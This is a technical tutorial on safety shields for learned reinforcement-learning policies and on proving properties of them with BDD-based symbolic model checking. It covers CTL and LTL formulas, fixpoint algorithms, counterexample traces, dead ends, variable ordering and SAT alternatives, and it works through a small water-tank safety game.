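# Symbolic model checking of finite safety shields for learned reinforcement-learning policies

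## Learned policies, shields and what a model checker is asked to prove

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a component that works alongside a learned policy and allows only the actions it classifies as safe. Training produces the policy, usually as a neural network, while an engineer writes the shield by hand or a program computes it from a safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment. If the safety-relevant part of the environment has finitely many states, a model checker (a program that tests whether a finite model satisfies a logical formula) can prove statements about the shield that cover every possible sequence of events in the model. Symbolic model checkers work on whole sets of states at once, often storing them as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are compact graphs that represent Boolean functions.

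### Reinforcement learning and the learned policy

An agent in reinforcement learning learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation of the current state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set S of states, an initial state, a set A of actions, a function P that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function R. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Training searches for a policy with the highest expected return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

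For a small problem, the policy can be a table with one row per state, which a person can read. A neural policy computes the action from the observation through layers of numerical weights. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) trained one to drive a simulated car around a block. The network had four inputs (two coordinates, and the sine and cosine of the heading), three hidden layers and eight outputs for the possible headings. It is tiny by current standards, but nobody can check every combination of input values one by one, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "turn away before the wall".

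Training does not guarantee that a policy is safe. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that an agent has to try actions to learn what they do, so it will sometimes try harmful ones. Penalties make the agent less likely to choose unsafe actions, but it may still choose one even after it has finished exploring.

### Where the shield sits in the loop

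A pre-shield takes the current state and returns a set of permitted actions, and the policy then chooses from that set. A post-shield takes the current state and the action the policy has chosen, passes the action on if it is permitted, and otherwise substitutes a permitted one. Alshiekh and colleagues called these "preemptive" and "post-posed" shielding. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write them as functions, σ_pre : S → 2^A and σ_post : S × A → A, where 2^A is the collection of all sets of actions.

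The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield is mostly practical. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm and with policies that are already trained, but replacing actions during training can bias what the agent learns.

Both kinds of shield need to be non-blocking, meaning that they permit at least one action in every reachable state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes this as the condition that the initial state has a permitted choice and every permitted choice leads only to states that also have one. Practical tools often include a fallback for states where the condition fails. The one that Pranger and Könighofer describe offers the least risky actions when none meets the required threshold. The system keeps running, but at a higher risk in those states than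 the user asked for.

### From hardware to learning agents

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) introduced shields in *Shield Synthesis* for hardware designs too complex for a model checker to verify and for bought-in components without source code. Their running example is a traffic-light controller for a highway and a farm road, with three requirements: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have a phase of red before green passes from one road to the other. They planted a bug that broke the third requirement in rare circumstances. At the faulty step the shield output red for both roads, and at the next step it went back to copying the controller's output.

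Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in a 2017 preprint, published at the AAAI conference in 2018. Bloem and colleagues had assumed that violations would be rare, but an exploring agent routinely tries unsafe actions. Könighofer and colleagues instead credit the first shields for reinforcement learning to a 2017 journal article on shield synthesis, and add that Fulton and Platzer independently introduced a related concept that relied on a theorem prover.

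### The environment model and the labelling function

Könighofer and colleagues explain shields using the example of a drone that delivers packages over a grid of cells. Buildings occupy some cells, including 5A and 5B, and a south-west wind may push the drone off course. If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it reaches 4B with probability p and crashes into the building in 5B with probability 1 − p.

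A shield with an absolute guarantee does not use p. It treats both outcomes as possible, as if an opponent controlled the wind. The environment model then reduces to a finite list of the states that may follow each action. For "north" in 4A, these are {4B, 5B}. Flying east from 4A may also end in 5B. The example considers only these two actions in 4A, so the shield must act earlier and keep the drone out of 4A.

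A shield must also plan ahead in the hot-water tank example that Alshiekh and colleagues describe. The level must stay below 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Those three seconds can add 6 litres, enough to raise the level from 94 litres to 100 but from 93 to only 99. The computed shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

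Both models describe only part of the world. The drone's model can leave out the air temperature, and even the delivery address, because neither affects collisions. This keeps the model small but limits the properties a model checker can verify. If the model leaves out the delivery cell, the checker cannot determine whether the drone can reach that cell.

A labelling function maps each full real or simulated state to a safety-relevant state of the finite model, which the shield receives as input. For the simulated car, the label recorded which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. Pranger and Könighofer call the mapping a "translation function", and in their software the user writes it by hand in Python. In an experiment with the Atari game *Seaquest*, Alshiekh and colleagues gave the learning agent only images of the screen but computed the shield's inputs from the simulator's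 internal state, so the shield had exact values for depth and oxygen. A real submarine would have to measure these values, and a proof about the finite model assumes that the labels are correct.

The model must also be conservative, meaning that its transitions include everything the real environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of an abstraction, which may be finite even when the real process has infinitely many states. A conservative model can include events that never happen, and a shield built on it will then forbid some harmless actions.

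The shielded model is the environment model restricted to the actions the shield permits. It has a transition from s to s′ exactly when the shield permits some action in s that can lead to s′. The model leaves the choice among permitted actions open to represent any policy, so it does not include the learned policy itself.

### Four formulas

A model checker needs the requirement as a formula. Temporal logic extends Boolean logic with operators for time, including G ("at every step from now on") and F ("at some step, now or later"). Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single infinite runs, and a model satisfies an LTL formula when all its runs do. Computation tree logic (CTL) treats the future as a branching tree and puts a quantifier in front of each temporal operator, either A (for all continuations from a state) or E (for at least one). The next four formulas are examples, in which "goal"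 means the delivery cell.

| Formula | Logic | Meaning for the drone | Runs concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG safe | CTL | On every run, the drone is in a safe cell at every step | All |
| EF goal | CTL | At least one run reaches the delivery cell | Some |
| AG EF goal | CTL | From every cell the drone can get to, at least one continuation reaches the delivery cell | Some, from each reachable state |
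| G F goal | LTL | On every run, the drone visits the delivery cell again and again without end | All |

The last two properties, AG EF goal and G F goal, look alike but are not equivalent. Suppose the shield lets the drone circle in open air forever but always leaves it a path to the delivery cell. AG EF goal is then true because the drone never gets trapped, but G F goal is false because in one permitted run the drone circles forever without reaching the cell.

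AG safe and G F goal are universal claims, which a single bad run refutes, whereas EF goal is existential and a single good run proves it. In a shielded model, that good run may depend on favourable policy choices and wind, since the model leaves both open. EF goal may therefore hold in the shielded model but fail for a particular policy behind the shield. AG EF goal combines universal and existential claims and has no equivalent in LTL.

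A second distinction is between safety and liveness properties. Alshiekh and colleagues define a safety specification as one for which every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. "The tank never falls below one litre" and "once open, the valve stays open for three seconds" are both safety specifications. No finite beginning is enough to show that a run violates a liveness property such as "the drone eventually reaches its target", because the drone may still arrive later. Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property, "the drone reaches its target within 30 minutes", which is violated if the drone has not arrived when the 30 minutes are up. Bloem and colleagues similarly bounded the reaction time when they turned common requirements with a liveness part into shields.

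Shields mostly enforce safety properties because it is clear when to intervene, at the last step where the shield can still prevent a violation. Liveness properties have no such step, and Könighofer and colleagues observe that if a shield forces a drone towards its target, the policy might have gone there by itself a minute later.

A shield that permits no actions once the drone is in a safe cell satisfies AG safe, because it leaves no unsafe runs. A proof of AG safe therefore means little until a separate check shows that the shield is non-blocking.

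### Computing a shield and checking one

Synthesis produces a shield from a specification and an environment model. For absolute guarantees, the usual method is to solve a safety game between the shield and the environment. Model checking takes an existing shield, whether generated by a synthesis tool or written as rules by an engineer, combines it with the environment model and checks whether the combined system satisfies a formula. If a universal formula such as AG safe fails, the checker can return a run that ends in an unsafe state.

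Shield synthesis is easy to confuse with shield verification because synthesis tools use model-checking algorithms internally. Pranger and Könighofer's tool, Tempest, computes for every state and action the lowest achievable probability of later reaching an unsafe state, and classifies the action as safe if that probability stays within a threshold. Tempest uses these computations to build the shield, not to test the finished one. The computations run on explicit-state models, which list states individually, and Pranger and Könighofer leave symbolic model checking to future work.

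There is still reason to check a synthesised shield, because an engineer installs the output of a particular program run on a particular input file. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (2022), a report on four editions of a contest between synthesis tools, argues that a synthesised system is correct by construction and so needs neither testing nor verification, but this is true only of the algorithm. According to *The Reactive Synthesis Competition* (2016), a model checker can compare each solution with its specification, although some solutions in 2014, and more in 2015, were too complex for this. *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (2016) counts the cases that ran out of time and calls them "(potential) solutions". A timeout does not show that a solution is wrong, but this label shows that the organisers did not take correctness by construction as settling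 the matter.

One place errors can enter is the specification, which may not express what its writer meant. Pranger and Könighofer define risk in words as the probability of violating the safety property, but their printed formula uses the symbol they introduced for the probability of satisfying it. Their example code correctly computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Implementing the printed formula literally would produce a shield that favors riskier actions. Running the same formula in a model checker would not reveal the mistake, but checking a separately written property, AG safe, probably would.

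Errors can also enter through the encoding, for instance when a cell number is off by one in the translation from map to model. They can also enter through the code, both in the synthesis tool and in whatever carries its result into the running system. Until recently, users of Tempest had to parse its output table by hand and build it into their own training software. Checking the table as installed covers that step, which a check inside the synthesis tool would miss. From the start, the tool by Bloem and colleagues could pass a finished shield to VIS, a separate model checker. But if synthesis and checking use the same environment model, the check will not detect an error in that model.

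Bloem and colleagues also saw a use for shields in certification. One could certify the shield, or the procedure that synthesises it, instead of a complex design, and the shield would enforce the critical requirements whatever the design does. This is the main attraction of shielding when the design is a neural network. The shield also leaves the network unchanged. Alshiekh and colleagues note that if training gives a rejected action the reward earned by the shield's replacement, an optimal policy can include unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay in place after training. AG safe can therefore hold for the shielded model even when the policy would fly into a building without the shield.

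## How binary decision diagrams check CTL and LTL

To prove AG safe, a model checker has to account for every state that the shielded model can reach. Listing the states works for a small shield, but the list grows quickly as the shield tracks more variables. A shield that tracks the distances to ten other vehicles, each rounded to one of 16 values, has 16¹⁰ safety-relevant states, or about a trillion. A symbolic model checker avoids listing states by representing a set of them with a BDD, which encodes the Boolean function that is true for exactly the states in the set.

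### The diagram and its two reduction rules

Suppose a shield tracks a water level from 0 to 7 in three bits: b2 (worth 4), b1 (worth 2) and b0 (worth 1). The safe levels are 1 to 6. A decision tree for this set tests b2 at the root, then b1, then b0. It has 7 decision nodes and 8 leaves, each holding 1 if the level is safe and 0 if it is not.

Applying two rules to such a tree until neither changes anything turns it into a BDD. The merging rule combines nodes with identical subgraphs, including leaves with the same value. The deletion rule removes a node whose two branches lead to the same node. Every path tests the variables in the same order, though it may skip some of them.

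For the water level, merging reduces the 8 leaves to 2. The b0 test that separates level 2 from level 3 has the answer 1 on both branches, as does the test that separates 4 from 5, so the deletion rule removes both tests. Five decision nodes remain:

| Node | Bit tested | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | b2 | go to n2 | go to n3 |
| n2 | b1 | go to n4 | answer 1 |
| n3 | b1 | answer 1 | go to n5 |
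| n4 | b0 | answer 0 | answer 1 |
| n5 | b0 | answer 1 | answer 0 |

Level 5 is 101 in binary. Its path runs from n1 to n3 and then straight to the answer 1, without reading b0.

In this example merging affects only the leaves, but for the function "an odd number of bits are 1" it also removes decision nodes. No test is redundant there, but the four b0 tests form two identical pairs, so merging again leaves five decision nodes. With n bits, the odd-parity diagram has 2n − 1 decision nodes, while the tree has 2ⁿ − 1.

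Bryant, in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986), proved that reduced diagrams are canonical, meaning that each Boolean function has exactly one under a fixed variable order. The proof is by induction on the number of variables the function depends on. The diagram of a constant function must be a single leaf. For any other function, setting the first variable it depends on to 0 and to 1 gives two functions that depend on fewer variables, so by the induction hypothesis each has a unique diagram. The diagram of the original function must then be a node for that variable with those two diagrams below it.

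Canonicity makes it easy to test whether a set is empty or two sets are equal, which is otherwise hard. A set is empty exactly when its diagram is the leaf 0, and two sets are equal exactly when their diagrams match. Brace, Rudell and Bryant describe a software package that keeps all nodes in a hash table. Looking up each node before creating it ensures that equal functions share one address in memory, so testing two sets for equality takes a single comparison.

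### Conjunction, negation and quantification

Negation exchanges the two leaves, which turns the set of safe states into the set of unsafe ones.

The conjunction of two diagrams represents the intersection of their sets. Bryant's Apply procedure computes it by walking down both diagrams together. At each step it takes the earlier of the two current variables in the order, follows the 0 branch in both diagrams, and then does the same for the 1 branch. If the current node in one diagram does not test that variable, the procedure stays at that node. When it reaches leaves in both diagrams, it combines their values with AND.

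The five-node diagram above is the conjunction of "the level is not 0" and "the level is not 7", which have three decision nodes each. When b2 = 0, the level cannot be 7, so the second function is the constant 1 and the conjunction reduces to "b1 or b0". When b2 = 1, the level cannot be 0, so the conjunction reduces to "not both b1 and b0". Each branch needs two nodes, and the root is the fifth.

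A plain recursive version of Apply would make exponentially many calls, so Bryant stored the result for each pair of nodes. This limits the work to roughly the product of the two diagrams' sizes. In his programs, 40 to 50 per cent of lookups found a stored result. Apply computes disjunction, implication and every other binary Boolean operation in the same way.

Existential quantification removes a variable from a function f by allowing either value for it:

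∃b. f = f with b set to 0, or f with b set to 1.

For the safe levels, setting b0 to 0 gives "b2 or b1", and setting it to 1 gives "not both b2 and b1". Their disjunction is always true, because some value of b0 gives a safe level whatever the top two bits are. Taking their conjunction instead gives universal quantification, which leaves levels 2 to 5, whose top two bits guarantee safety.

Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, built a complete model checker from these operations and one more, the renaming of variables.

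### Encoding the shielded model

A model with m states needs log₂ m bits, rounded up, to give each state its own code. A drone's map with 25 cells takes 5 bits and leaves 7 codes unused. The encoding has to exclude the spare codes or assign them to existing cells, since otherwise the checker may explore cells that do not exist. Actions get their own bits, and four flight directions take two.

The checker represents the state after a step with a second copy of the state variables, marked with a prime. The transition relation T(s, a, s′) is true when action a can lead from state s to state s′ in the environment model. For the drone in cell 4A, T is true of (4A, north, 4B) and, because of the wind, also of (4A, north, 5B).

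These triples can be described with equations instead of being listed. *Symbolic Model Checking* (2025), a guide to verification with BDDs, gives the example of a two-bit counter with low bit x and high bit y, whose whole relation is x′ = not x and y′ = y xor x. A counter with n bits has 2ⁿ transitions but needs only one short equation per bit. Shields often contain counters, for instance to track how long a valve has been open.

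The shield adds a permission relation P(s, a), which is true when the shield allows action a in state s. For a pre-shield, this is the list of permitted actions. For a post-shield, P must describe the shield's output, so P(s, a) is true when the shield outputs a for some action proposed in s. If a post-shield replaces "north" with "hover", then "hover" belongs in P even if the policy never proposes it.

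The transitions of the shielded model are

T_P(s, s′) = ∃a. P(s, a) ∧ T(s, a, s′),

where ∧ means "and". The quantifier over a leaves the policy's choice open, and T_P no longer separates that choice from the wind's. That is right for checking a universal property, because neither choice may cause a violation. Synthesis needs the separation, since the shield has to find an action that is safe for all outcomes of the wind.

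Everything that follows depends on one operation, which finds the states that can enter a set Z in one step:

Pre(Z)(s) = ∃s′. T_P(s, s′) ∧ Z(s′).

The checker renames the variables of Z to their primed copies, conjoins the result with T_P and quantifies the primed variables away. Even if Z contains a million states, this takes one sequence of diagram operations, and the amount of computation depends on the sizes of the diagrams.

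### CTL formulas as fixpoints

The CTL formula EX p means that some successor satisfies p, so the set of states that satisfy it is Pre(p). Operators that look further ahead need repetition. A state satisfies EF p, "some run reaches p", if p holds in it already or if a successor satisfies EF p. The set is therefore a solution of

Z = p ∨ Pre(Z),

where ∨ means "or". The checker starts with the empty set and applies the right-hand side again and again. The first round gives the states where p holds, the second adds those one step away, the third those two steps away. When a round adds nothing, the set is a fixpoint, a set that the equation maps to itself.

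The equation can have other solutions. Suppose the drone can circle between two cells from which it can never reach p. Each cell is a predecessor of the other, so adding both to Z gives another solution. Starting from the empty set yields the least fixpoint, which leaves such pairs out.

For EG p, "some run satisfies p at every step", the equation is

Z = p ∧ Pre(Z),

and here the circling pair belongs in the answer. If p holds in both cells, the drone can circle there forever and p will hold throughout. The checker starts with all states and removes, round by round, those where p fails or that have no successor left in the set. The result is the greatest fixpoint.

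The universal operators can be written as negations of existential ones. AG p is equivalent to ¬EF ¬p, where ¬ means "not", because p holds in every state of every run exactly when no run reaches a state where p fails. Similarly, AF p, "every run eventually reaches p", is equivalent to ¬EG ¬p. To prove AG safe, the checker computes all states from which an unsafe state is reachable and confirms that no initial state is among them.

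The checker evaluates nested formulas from the inside out. For AG EF goal, it first computes the set W of states that can reach the delivery cell and then checks AG W. An ordinary diagram represents W, so the checker can use it like any other set in the second computation.

Both kinds of iteration must end because the sets for EF only grow, those for EG only shrink, and there are finitely many states. EF takes about as many rounds as the number of steps needed to reach p from the farthest state that can reach it, which is usually far below the number of states. Burch and colleagues also describe iterative squaring, which doubles the path length covered in each round. It needs a diagram for all pairs of states connected by a path, which they warn is often too large to build.

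A checker can also compute the set of reachable states by searching forward from the initial states. If this set has already been computed, NuSMV, an open-source model checker, uses it to restrict the evaluation of CTL formulas. This saves effort on states that never occur.

### Counterexample traces

When AG safe fails, the rounds of the EF computation contain a route to the violation. Suppose an initial state first appeared in round 5. It then has a successor that first appeared in round 4, which has one from round 3, and so on down to an unsafe state in round 1. The checker picks one such successor at each step, which is fast because finding one member of a set takes time proportional to the number of variables. The result is a shortest trace from that initial state to a violation.

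The trace from T_P lists only states, because quantification removed the actions. To show an engineer what went wrong, the checker has to use P and T to find a permitted action that could have caused each step. The faulty permission may occur several steps before the end of the trace, as when a shield lets the drone enter 4A.

McMillan's doctoral thesis, *Symbolic Model Checking* (1992), introduced the SMV model checker and gives evidence that such traces are useful on real designs. McMillan used SMV to check the protocol that kept the memory caches of a commercial multiprocessor consistent. SMV found subtle errors caused by complicated sequences of events that random simulation would very rarely have produced.

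A single trace cannot fully explain some failures. If AG EF goal is false, the checker can show a route to a state from which the drone can no longer reach the delivery cell, but no single run can prove that the cell is unreachable from there, because that claim covers all continuations. A failed AF formula has a different kind of trace, a finite beginning followed by a loop that the run can repeat forever without reaching the desired state.

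### Dead ends and formulas that hold for lack of runs

Burch and colleagues define a path as an infinite sequence of states, and they define CTL for models in which every state has a successor. A shield can violate this requirement.

An engineer might write the drone's shield as a one-step rule that forbids every action that may take the drone into a building. This rule lets the drone enter 4A, which has no buildings, but then forbids both north and east. The shielded model now has a state with no successor, yet AG safe still holds.

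AF goal is affected more badly. When the checker computes EG ¬goal, it removes 4A because 4A has no successor. It therefore counts 4A as satisfying AF goal, even though the drone is stuck there. The formula holds vacuously because no infinite run starts from 4A. Existential formulas do not have this weakness, and AG EF goal would fail at 4A.

The remedy is to check the non-blocking condition separately: ∃a. P(s, a) must hold in every reachable state. A related test, AG EX true ("every reachable state has a successor"), also detects gaps in T, where the shield permits an action but the environment model gives no outcome for it. Both checks are needed. Modellers sometimes repair dead ends by adding self-loops, and AG EX true then holds even though the shield still permits no action in those states.

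### Checking an LTL formula

A checker tests an LTL formula by looking for a single run that violates it, because the formula describes whole runs and its truth cannot be computed state by state from the truth of its parts. *Another Look at LTL Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and Hamaguchi, 1994) shows how to do this with an unmodified CTL model checker. The property G F goal, "the drone visits the delivery cell again and again", illustrates the steps.

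**Negate the formula.** A violating run satisfies F G ¬goal: from some step on, the drone never visits the delivery cell again.

The checker builds a tableau, a finite model whose states carry extra bits about the future of the run. This formula needs two bits, u and w. Bit u means that the drone will be at the goal at some later step, and bit w means that the drone will stay away from the goal from some later step on. The tableau's transition relation links each bit to the next state. For example, u is true now exactly when, at the next step, the drone is at the goal or u is true.

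Each state in the product of the shielded model and the tableau consists of a model state and values for u and w. A transition must satisfy both T_P and the tableau's relation, so the conjunction of their two diagrams gives the product's transition relation. The search starts from the initial states where u and w imply that F G ¬goal is true.

**Search for a fair cycle.** The transition relation alone allows u to stay true forever even if the drone never reaches the goal, because u can hold at each step just by holding at the next. Clarke and colleagues exclude such runs with fairness constraints, conditions that must hold infinitely often along a run. For u the condition is "the drone is at the goal, or u is false". For w it is "w is false, or the drone is away from the goal for good". The checker then searches the product for an infinite run that satisfies both conditions infinitely often.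 In a finite model, if such a run exists, there is also one that ends in a repeating cycle.

If the shield lets the drone circle in open air forever, the run with u false and w true at every step passes all the tests, and the checker reports it as a counterexample. In a run that visits the goal infinitely often, u must be true throughout, and w never changes. If w is true, its fairness condition fails at every step. If w is false, the run does not start in a state where F G ¬goal is true. The checker correctly finds no violation in either case.

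The checker searches for fair cycles by computing the largest set Z of states from which, for each fairness condition, the run can take at least one step and then reach a state in Z where that condition holds. This computation has a least fixpoint ("can reach") inside a greatest fixpoint ("the largest set"). Burch and colleagues note that the number of iterations can then be as high as the square of the longest distance between states in the model.

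The tableau can create dead ends in the product, at states whose bits place contradictory requirements on the next step. The algorithm correctly ignores these states, because LTL concerns only infinite runs, but it also ignores the shield's dead ends. If the environment model treats a crash as the end of the run and gives the crashed state no successor, then no infinite run contains a crash, and the LTL formula G safe holds even when the shield allows one. A crashed state therefore needs a transition to itself. The CTL computation of AG safe described above would find the crash without this transition, because it looks for a reachable unsafe state and does not require the run to continue.

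### Fairness constraints as assumptions

An engineer can also add fairness constraints by hand. The wind model may allow a south-west wind at every step, an unrealistic run that would make G F goal false. The constraint "the air is calm infinitely often" excludes such runs. CTL cannot express this kind of condition, so Burch and colleagues redefined the quantifiers A and E to refer only to fair runs.

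The proof then covers only runs that satisfy the constraint. A constraint on the wind is an assumption about the weather, but ruling out the endlessly circling drone would require a constraint on the policy, such as "the policy heads for the delivery cell infinitely often". Neither the shield nor the environment model ensures that a neural network satisfies this constraint.

Fairness also brings back the problem with dead ends in CTL. The fair version of EF p requires a reachable state where p holds and a fair run begins. No fair run begins in a crashed state without successors, so the search for unsafe states misses it. It is safer to check AG safe and the non-blocking condition without fairness constraints.

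### The cost of longer formulas

When a checker lists states explicitly, the time to check a CTL formula grows in proportion to the length of the formula and the size of the model. Clarke and colleagues cite a 1982 proof that LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. They also cite a later algorithm by Lichtenstein and Pnueli that takes time linear in the size of the model but exponential in the length of the formula.

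The exponential growth in LTL checking comes from the tableau, whose number of states doubles with every extra bit. A symbolic checker represents the tableau as another Boolean formula, and each "next" or "until" in the specification adds one variable to the diagrams. Clarke and colleagues compared the two logics on standard circuits, using properties that both can express. LTL checking took at most twice the time and memory of CTL checking. They tested only a small set of examples with short formulas, and the worst case remains exponential.

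Many specifications also do not need the full search. If the negated formula only requires a bad state to occur, as with G safe, plain reachability is enough as long as every state has a successor. Bloem, Ravi and Somenzi used this kind of observation in *Efficient Decision Procedures for Model Checking of Linear Time Logic Properties* to build an algorithm that classifies tableaux by their structure and applies a suitable procedure to each class.

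### What makes a diagram large

The size of the model checker's diagrams depends heavily on the order of the variables. Bryant's example is a function of n pairs of variables that is true when both members of at least one pair are 1. If the order puts the members of each pair next to each other, the diagram has 2n + 2 nodes, counting the two leaves. If it puts all the first members before all the second members, the diagram has 2ⁿ⁺¹. For 20 pairs, the first order gives 42 nodes and the second gives more than two million.

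Bryant explains the difference by imagining a machine that reads the variables in order and then outputs the function's value. If the variables in each pair are adjacent, the machine only has to store whether it has already seen a complete pair and the value of the previous variable. If they are separated, it must store all of the first n values, and the diagram needs separate branches for the 2ⁿ possibilities.

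Transition relations have this paired structure because each state variable has a primed copy. For example, the relation "nothing changes" requires every bit to equal its copy. If each bit is next to its copy in the variable order, the diagram has 3 decision nodes per bit, or 60 for 20 bits. If all the unprimed bits come first, it has 3 · 2²⁰ − 3, again more than three million. Since most steps of a typical system leave most variables unchanged, symbolic model checkers normally interleave the two copies.

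Finding the best variable order is computationally hard, but finding an acceptable one is often easy. Bryant verified arithmetic circuits for words of up to 64 bits with the first order he tried, which interleaved the bits of the two input words. The largest diagram grew from 197 nodes at 4 bits to 2,897 at 64 bits. Checking every input to the 64-bit circuit separately would have required 2.2 × 10⁴⁰ cases. Modern BDD packages can also reorder variables automatically during a computation.

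For some functions, no variable order keeps the diagram small. Bryant proved that at least one output bit of an integer multiplier needs a diagram that grows exponentially with the word size under every order. The lecture slides *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* give a total of 40,563,945 nodes for all the outputs of a 16-bit multiplier. This growth matters for a shield whose rule multiplies speed by reaction time to get a stopping distance. It is harmless with coarse values, since Bryant found that no output needed more than 5,000 nodes for words of up to 8 bits. Above 10 bits, some outputs needed more than 100,000.

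A checker can run out of memory even when the final diagram would have only a few nodes, because the intermediate diagrams can be much larger. Computing Pre(Z), for example, first builds a diagram over both copies of the state variables and then quantifies one copy away. Similarly, the set of states within seven steps of a crash may have an irregular shape, even if the set of states that can reach a crash in any number of steps is simple.

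Partitioned transition relations reduce this problem. If T is a conjunction of smaller relations, one for each variable, the checker can keep them separate and conjoin them with Z one at a time. As soon as no remaining part mentions a primed variable, it quantifies that variable away. For two variables, this replaces

∃s₁′. ∃s₂′. T₁(s, s₁′) ∧ T₂(s, s₂′) ∧ Z(s₁′, s₂′)

with

∃s₁′. T₁(s, s₁′) ∧ (∃s₂′. T₂(s, s₂′) ∧ Z(s₁′, s₂′)),

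which has the same value but never builds the full relation.

With a shield, the transition relation T_P can also be divided by action. If there are four flight directions, the checker can compute the predecessors of Z under each direction separately, intersect each result with the states where P permits that direction, and take the union. It then never has to build T_P as one diagram.

### Early state counts and the move to SAT solvers

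Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990) titled their first conference paper on the method *Symbolic model checking: 10²⁰ states and beyond*. In the 1992 journal version, Burch and colleagues compared that figure with earlier programs that listed states individually, which could handle at most about 10⁸ states. Their test cases were simple processor pipelines that read two registers, combined them and wrote back the result. The largest, with 12 bits per register, had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. For an 8-bit version, the transition relation took 42,000 nodes and the check took about 22 minutes on a Sun workstation.

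These numbers made the method famous, but the state count is a poor measure of how difficult a model is. The pipelines repeated the same circuit for every bit and passed only a fixed amount of information from one bit position to the next, so the transition relation grew only linearly with the number of bits. Burch and colleagues expected a multiplication instruction to make the diagrams unmanageable, and they stressed that BDDs do not improve the worst case.

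Since then, much of hardware verification has moved to SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a Boolean formula true. In bounded model checking, the checker writes out k copies of the transition relation, one per step, and uses the solver to search for a run of length k that ends in an unsafe state. This method doesn't need a canonical diagram or a good variable order, and it often finds errors in designs with far too many variables for BDDs. If the solver finds no such run, this shows only that the unsafe states can't be reached within the lengths tried.

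Other SAT-based algorithms, such as IC3, can prove that no violation exists on paths of any length. They search for an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains all initial states, contains no unsafe state, and has no transition leading out of it. An invariant for T_P proves AG safe, and a separate program can confirm the invariant with three fairly simple checks.

SAT-based methods are usually the better choice for designs with hundreds or thousands of state bits, and for finding errors quickly. BDDs are still a good choice when the model has a few dozen bits, when the formula nests quantifiers as AG EF goal does, or when someone needs the whole set of states that satisfy a formula. Shield models often have only a few dozen bits, because their designers keep the safety-relevant state small. For the smallest shields, listing the states explicitly works just as well.

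### NuSMV and nuXmv

NuSMV is a reimplementation and extension of McMillan's SMV. The user describes the variables, the initial states and the transitions in a text file and adds CTL or LTL specifications. The manual page *LTL model checking* describes the tableau method explained above. NuSMV also offers bounded model checking with a SAT solver. Its successor, nuXmv, accepts the same language and adds IC3 and related algorithms. It also supports models with unbounded integers and real numbers, using solvers that combine Boolean logic with arithmetic.

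An engineer can check a shield with either tool by declaring the action as an input variable, writing T as the rules for the next state and adding P as a constraint on the transitions. The constraint can create dead ends, because it can rule out all successors of a state without making the file invalid. Assignments avoid this by giving each variable a next value in every state. NuSMV's check_fsm command tests whether every state has a successor and displays a deadlocked state if it finds one.

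## Proofs about the shield, with a small example worked in full

Synthesis finds a shield's permissions by solving a safety game between the shield and the environment. The shield wins a play if every state in it is safe, and otherwise the environment wins. The environment may choose any response that its model allows, however unlikely.

A strategy gives the shield's choice in each situation. In a safety game, this choice can depend on the current state alone, because a shield that can win can also win without remembering earlier states. The winning region is the set of states from which the shield has a winning strategy, and it determines which actions the shield permits.

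### A tank with 32 states

Alshiekh and colleagues' game for the 100-litre hot-water tank has 602 states, too many to follow by hand. A much smaller tank still has the difficulty that opening the valve commits the shield for longer than one step.

The small tank's water level is a whole number from 0 to 7. Levels 0 and 7 are unsafe, and they are absorbing, meaning that a run that enters one of them stays there. The valve is open or closed, and a flag reads "free" or "hold". At each step there are two possible actions:

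- "Open" sets the valve to open, and the level rises by 1 or 2. A rise past 7 counts as 7.
- "Close" sets the valve to closed, and the level falls by 0 or 1.

After a switch, the valve must keep its new setting for one more step. An action that changes the setting therefore sets the flag to "hold". In a "hold" state, the only available action keeps the setting and returns the flag to "free". The triple (3, closed, free) means level 3 with the valve closed and free to switch.

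The level takes three bits, and the valve and the flag take one each. All 32 bit patterns encode states, and the 24 states with a level from 1 to 6 are safe.

The environment chooses only the size of each rise or fall, and it does so after the action. If it announced the coming rise before the action, the shield could permit "open" in (3, closed, free) whenever that rise was 1. A real shield has to decide without knowing the rise, and the computation below shows that "open" is then unsafe in this state. Alshiekh and colleagues use a game in which the environment moves first, but its move is the current observation, which a real shield also has before the action.

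### Computing the winning region

The algorithm starts with all safe states and repeatedly removes those that the shield cannot defend:

W₀ = the safe states

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∩ {s : some available action in s has all its successors in Wᵢ}

It stops when a round removes nothing. With the transition relation T from the previous section, the condition in braces is

∃a. (E(s, a) ∧ ∀s′. (T(s, a, s′) → Wᵢ(s′))),

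where E(s, a) means that action a is available in s, so that T gives it at least one successor. The operation Pre, which model checkers use, has "there exists" for both the action and the response. Here the response has "for all". BDD packages support both quantifiers, and *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* gives this as one reason why synthesis tools usually work with BDDs.

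E is easy to leave out by mistake. "Close" is not available in (5, open, hold), so T gives it no successor, and "every successor lies in Wᵢ" is vacuously true. Without E, the algorithm would keep all 24 safe states, and the shield would permit an action that has no outcome in the model. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) rules this out by defining a game so that T has a next state for every combination of state and inputs.

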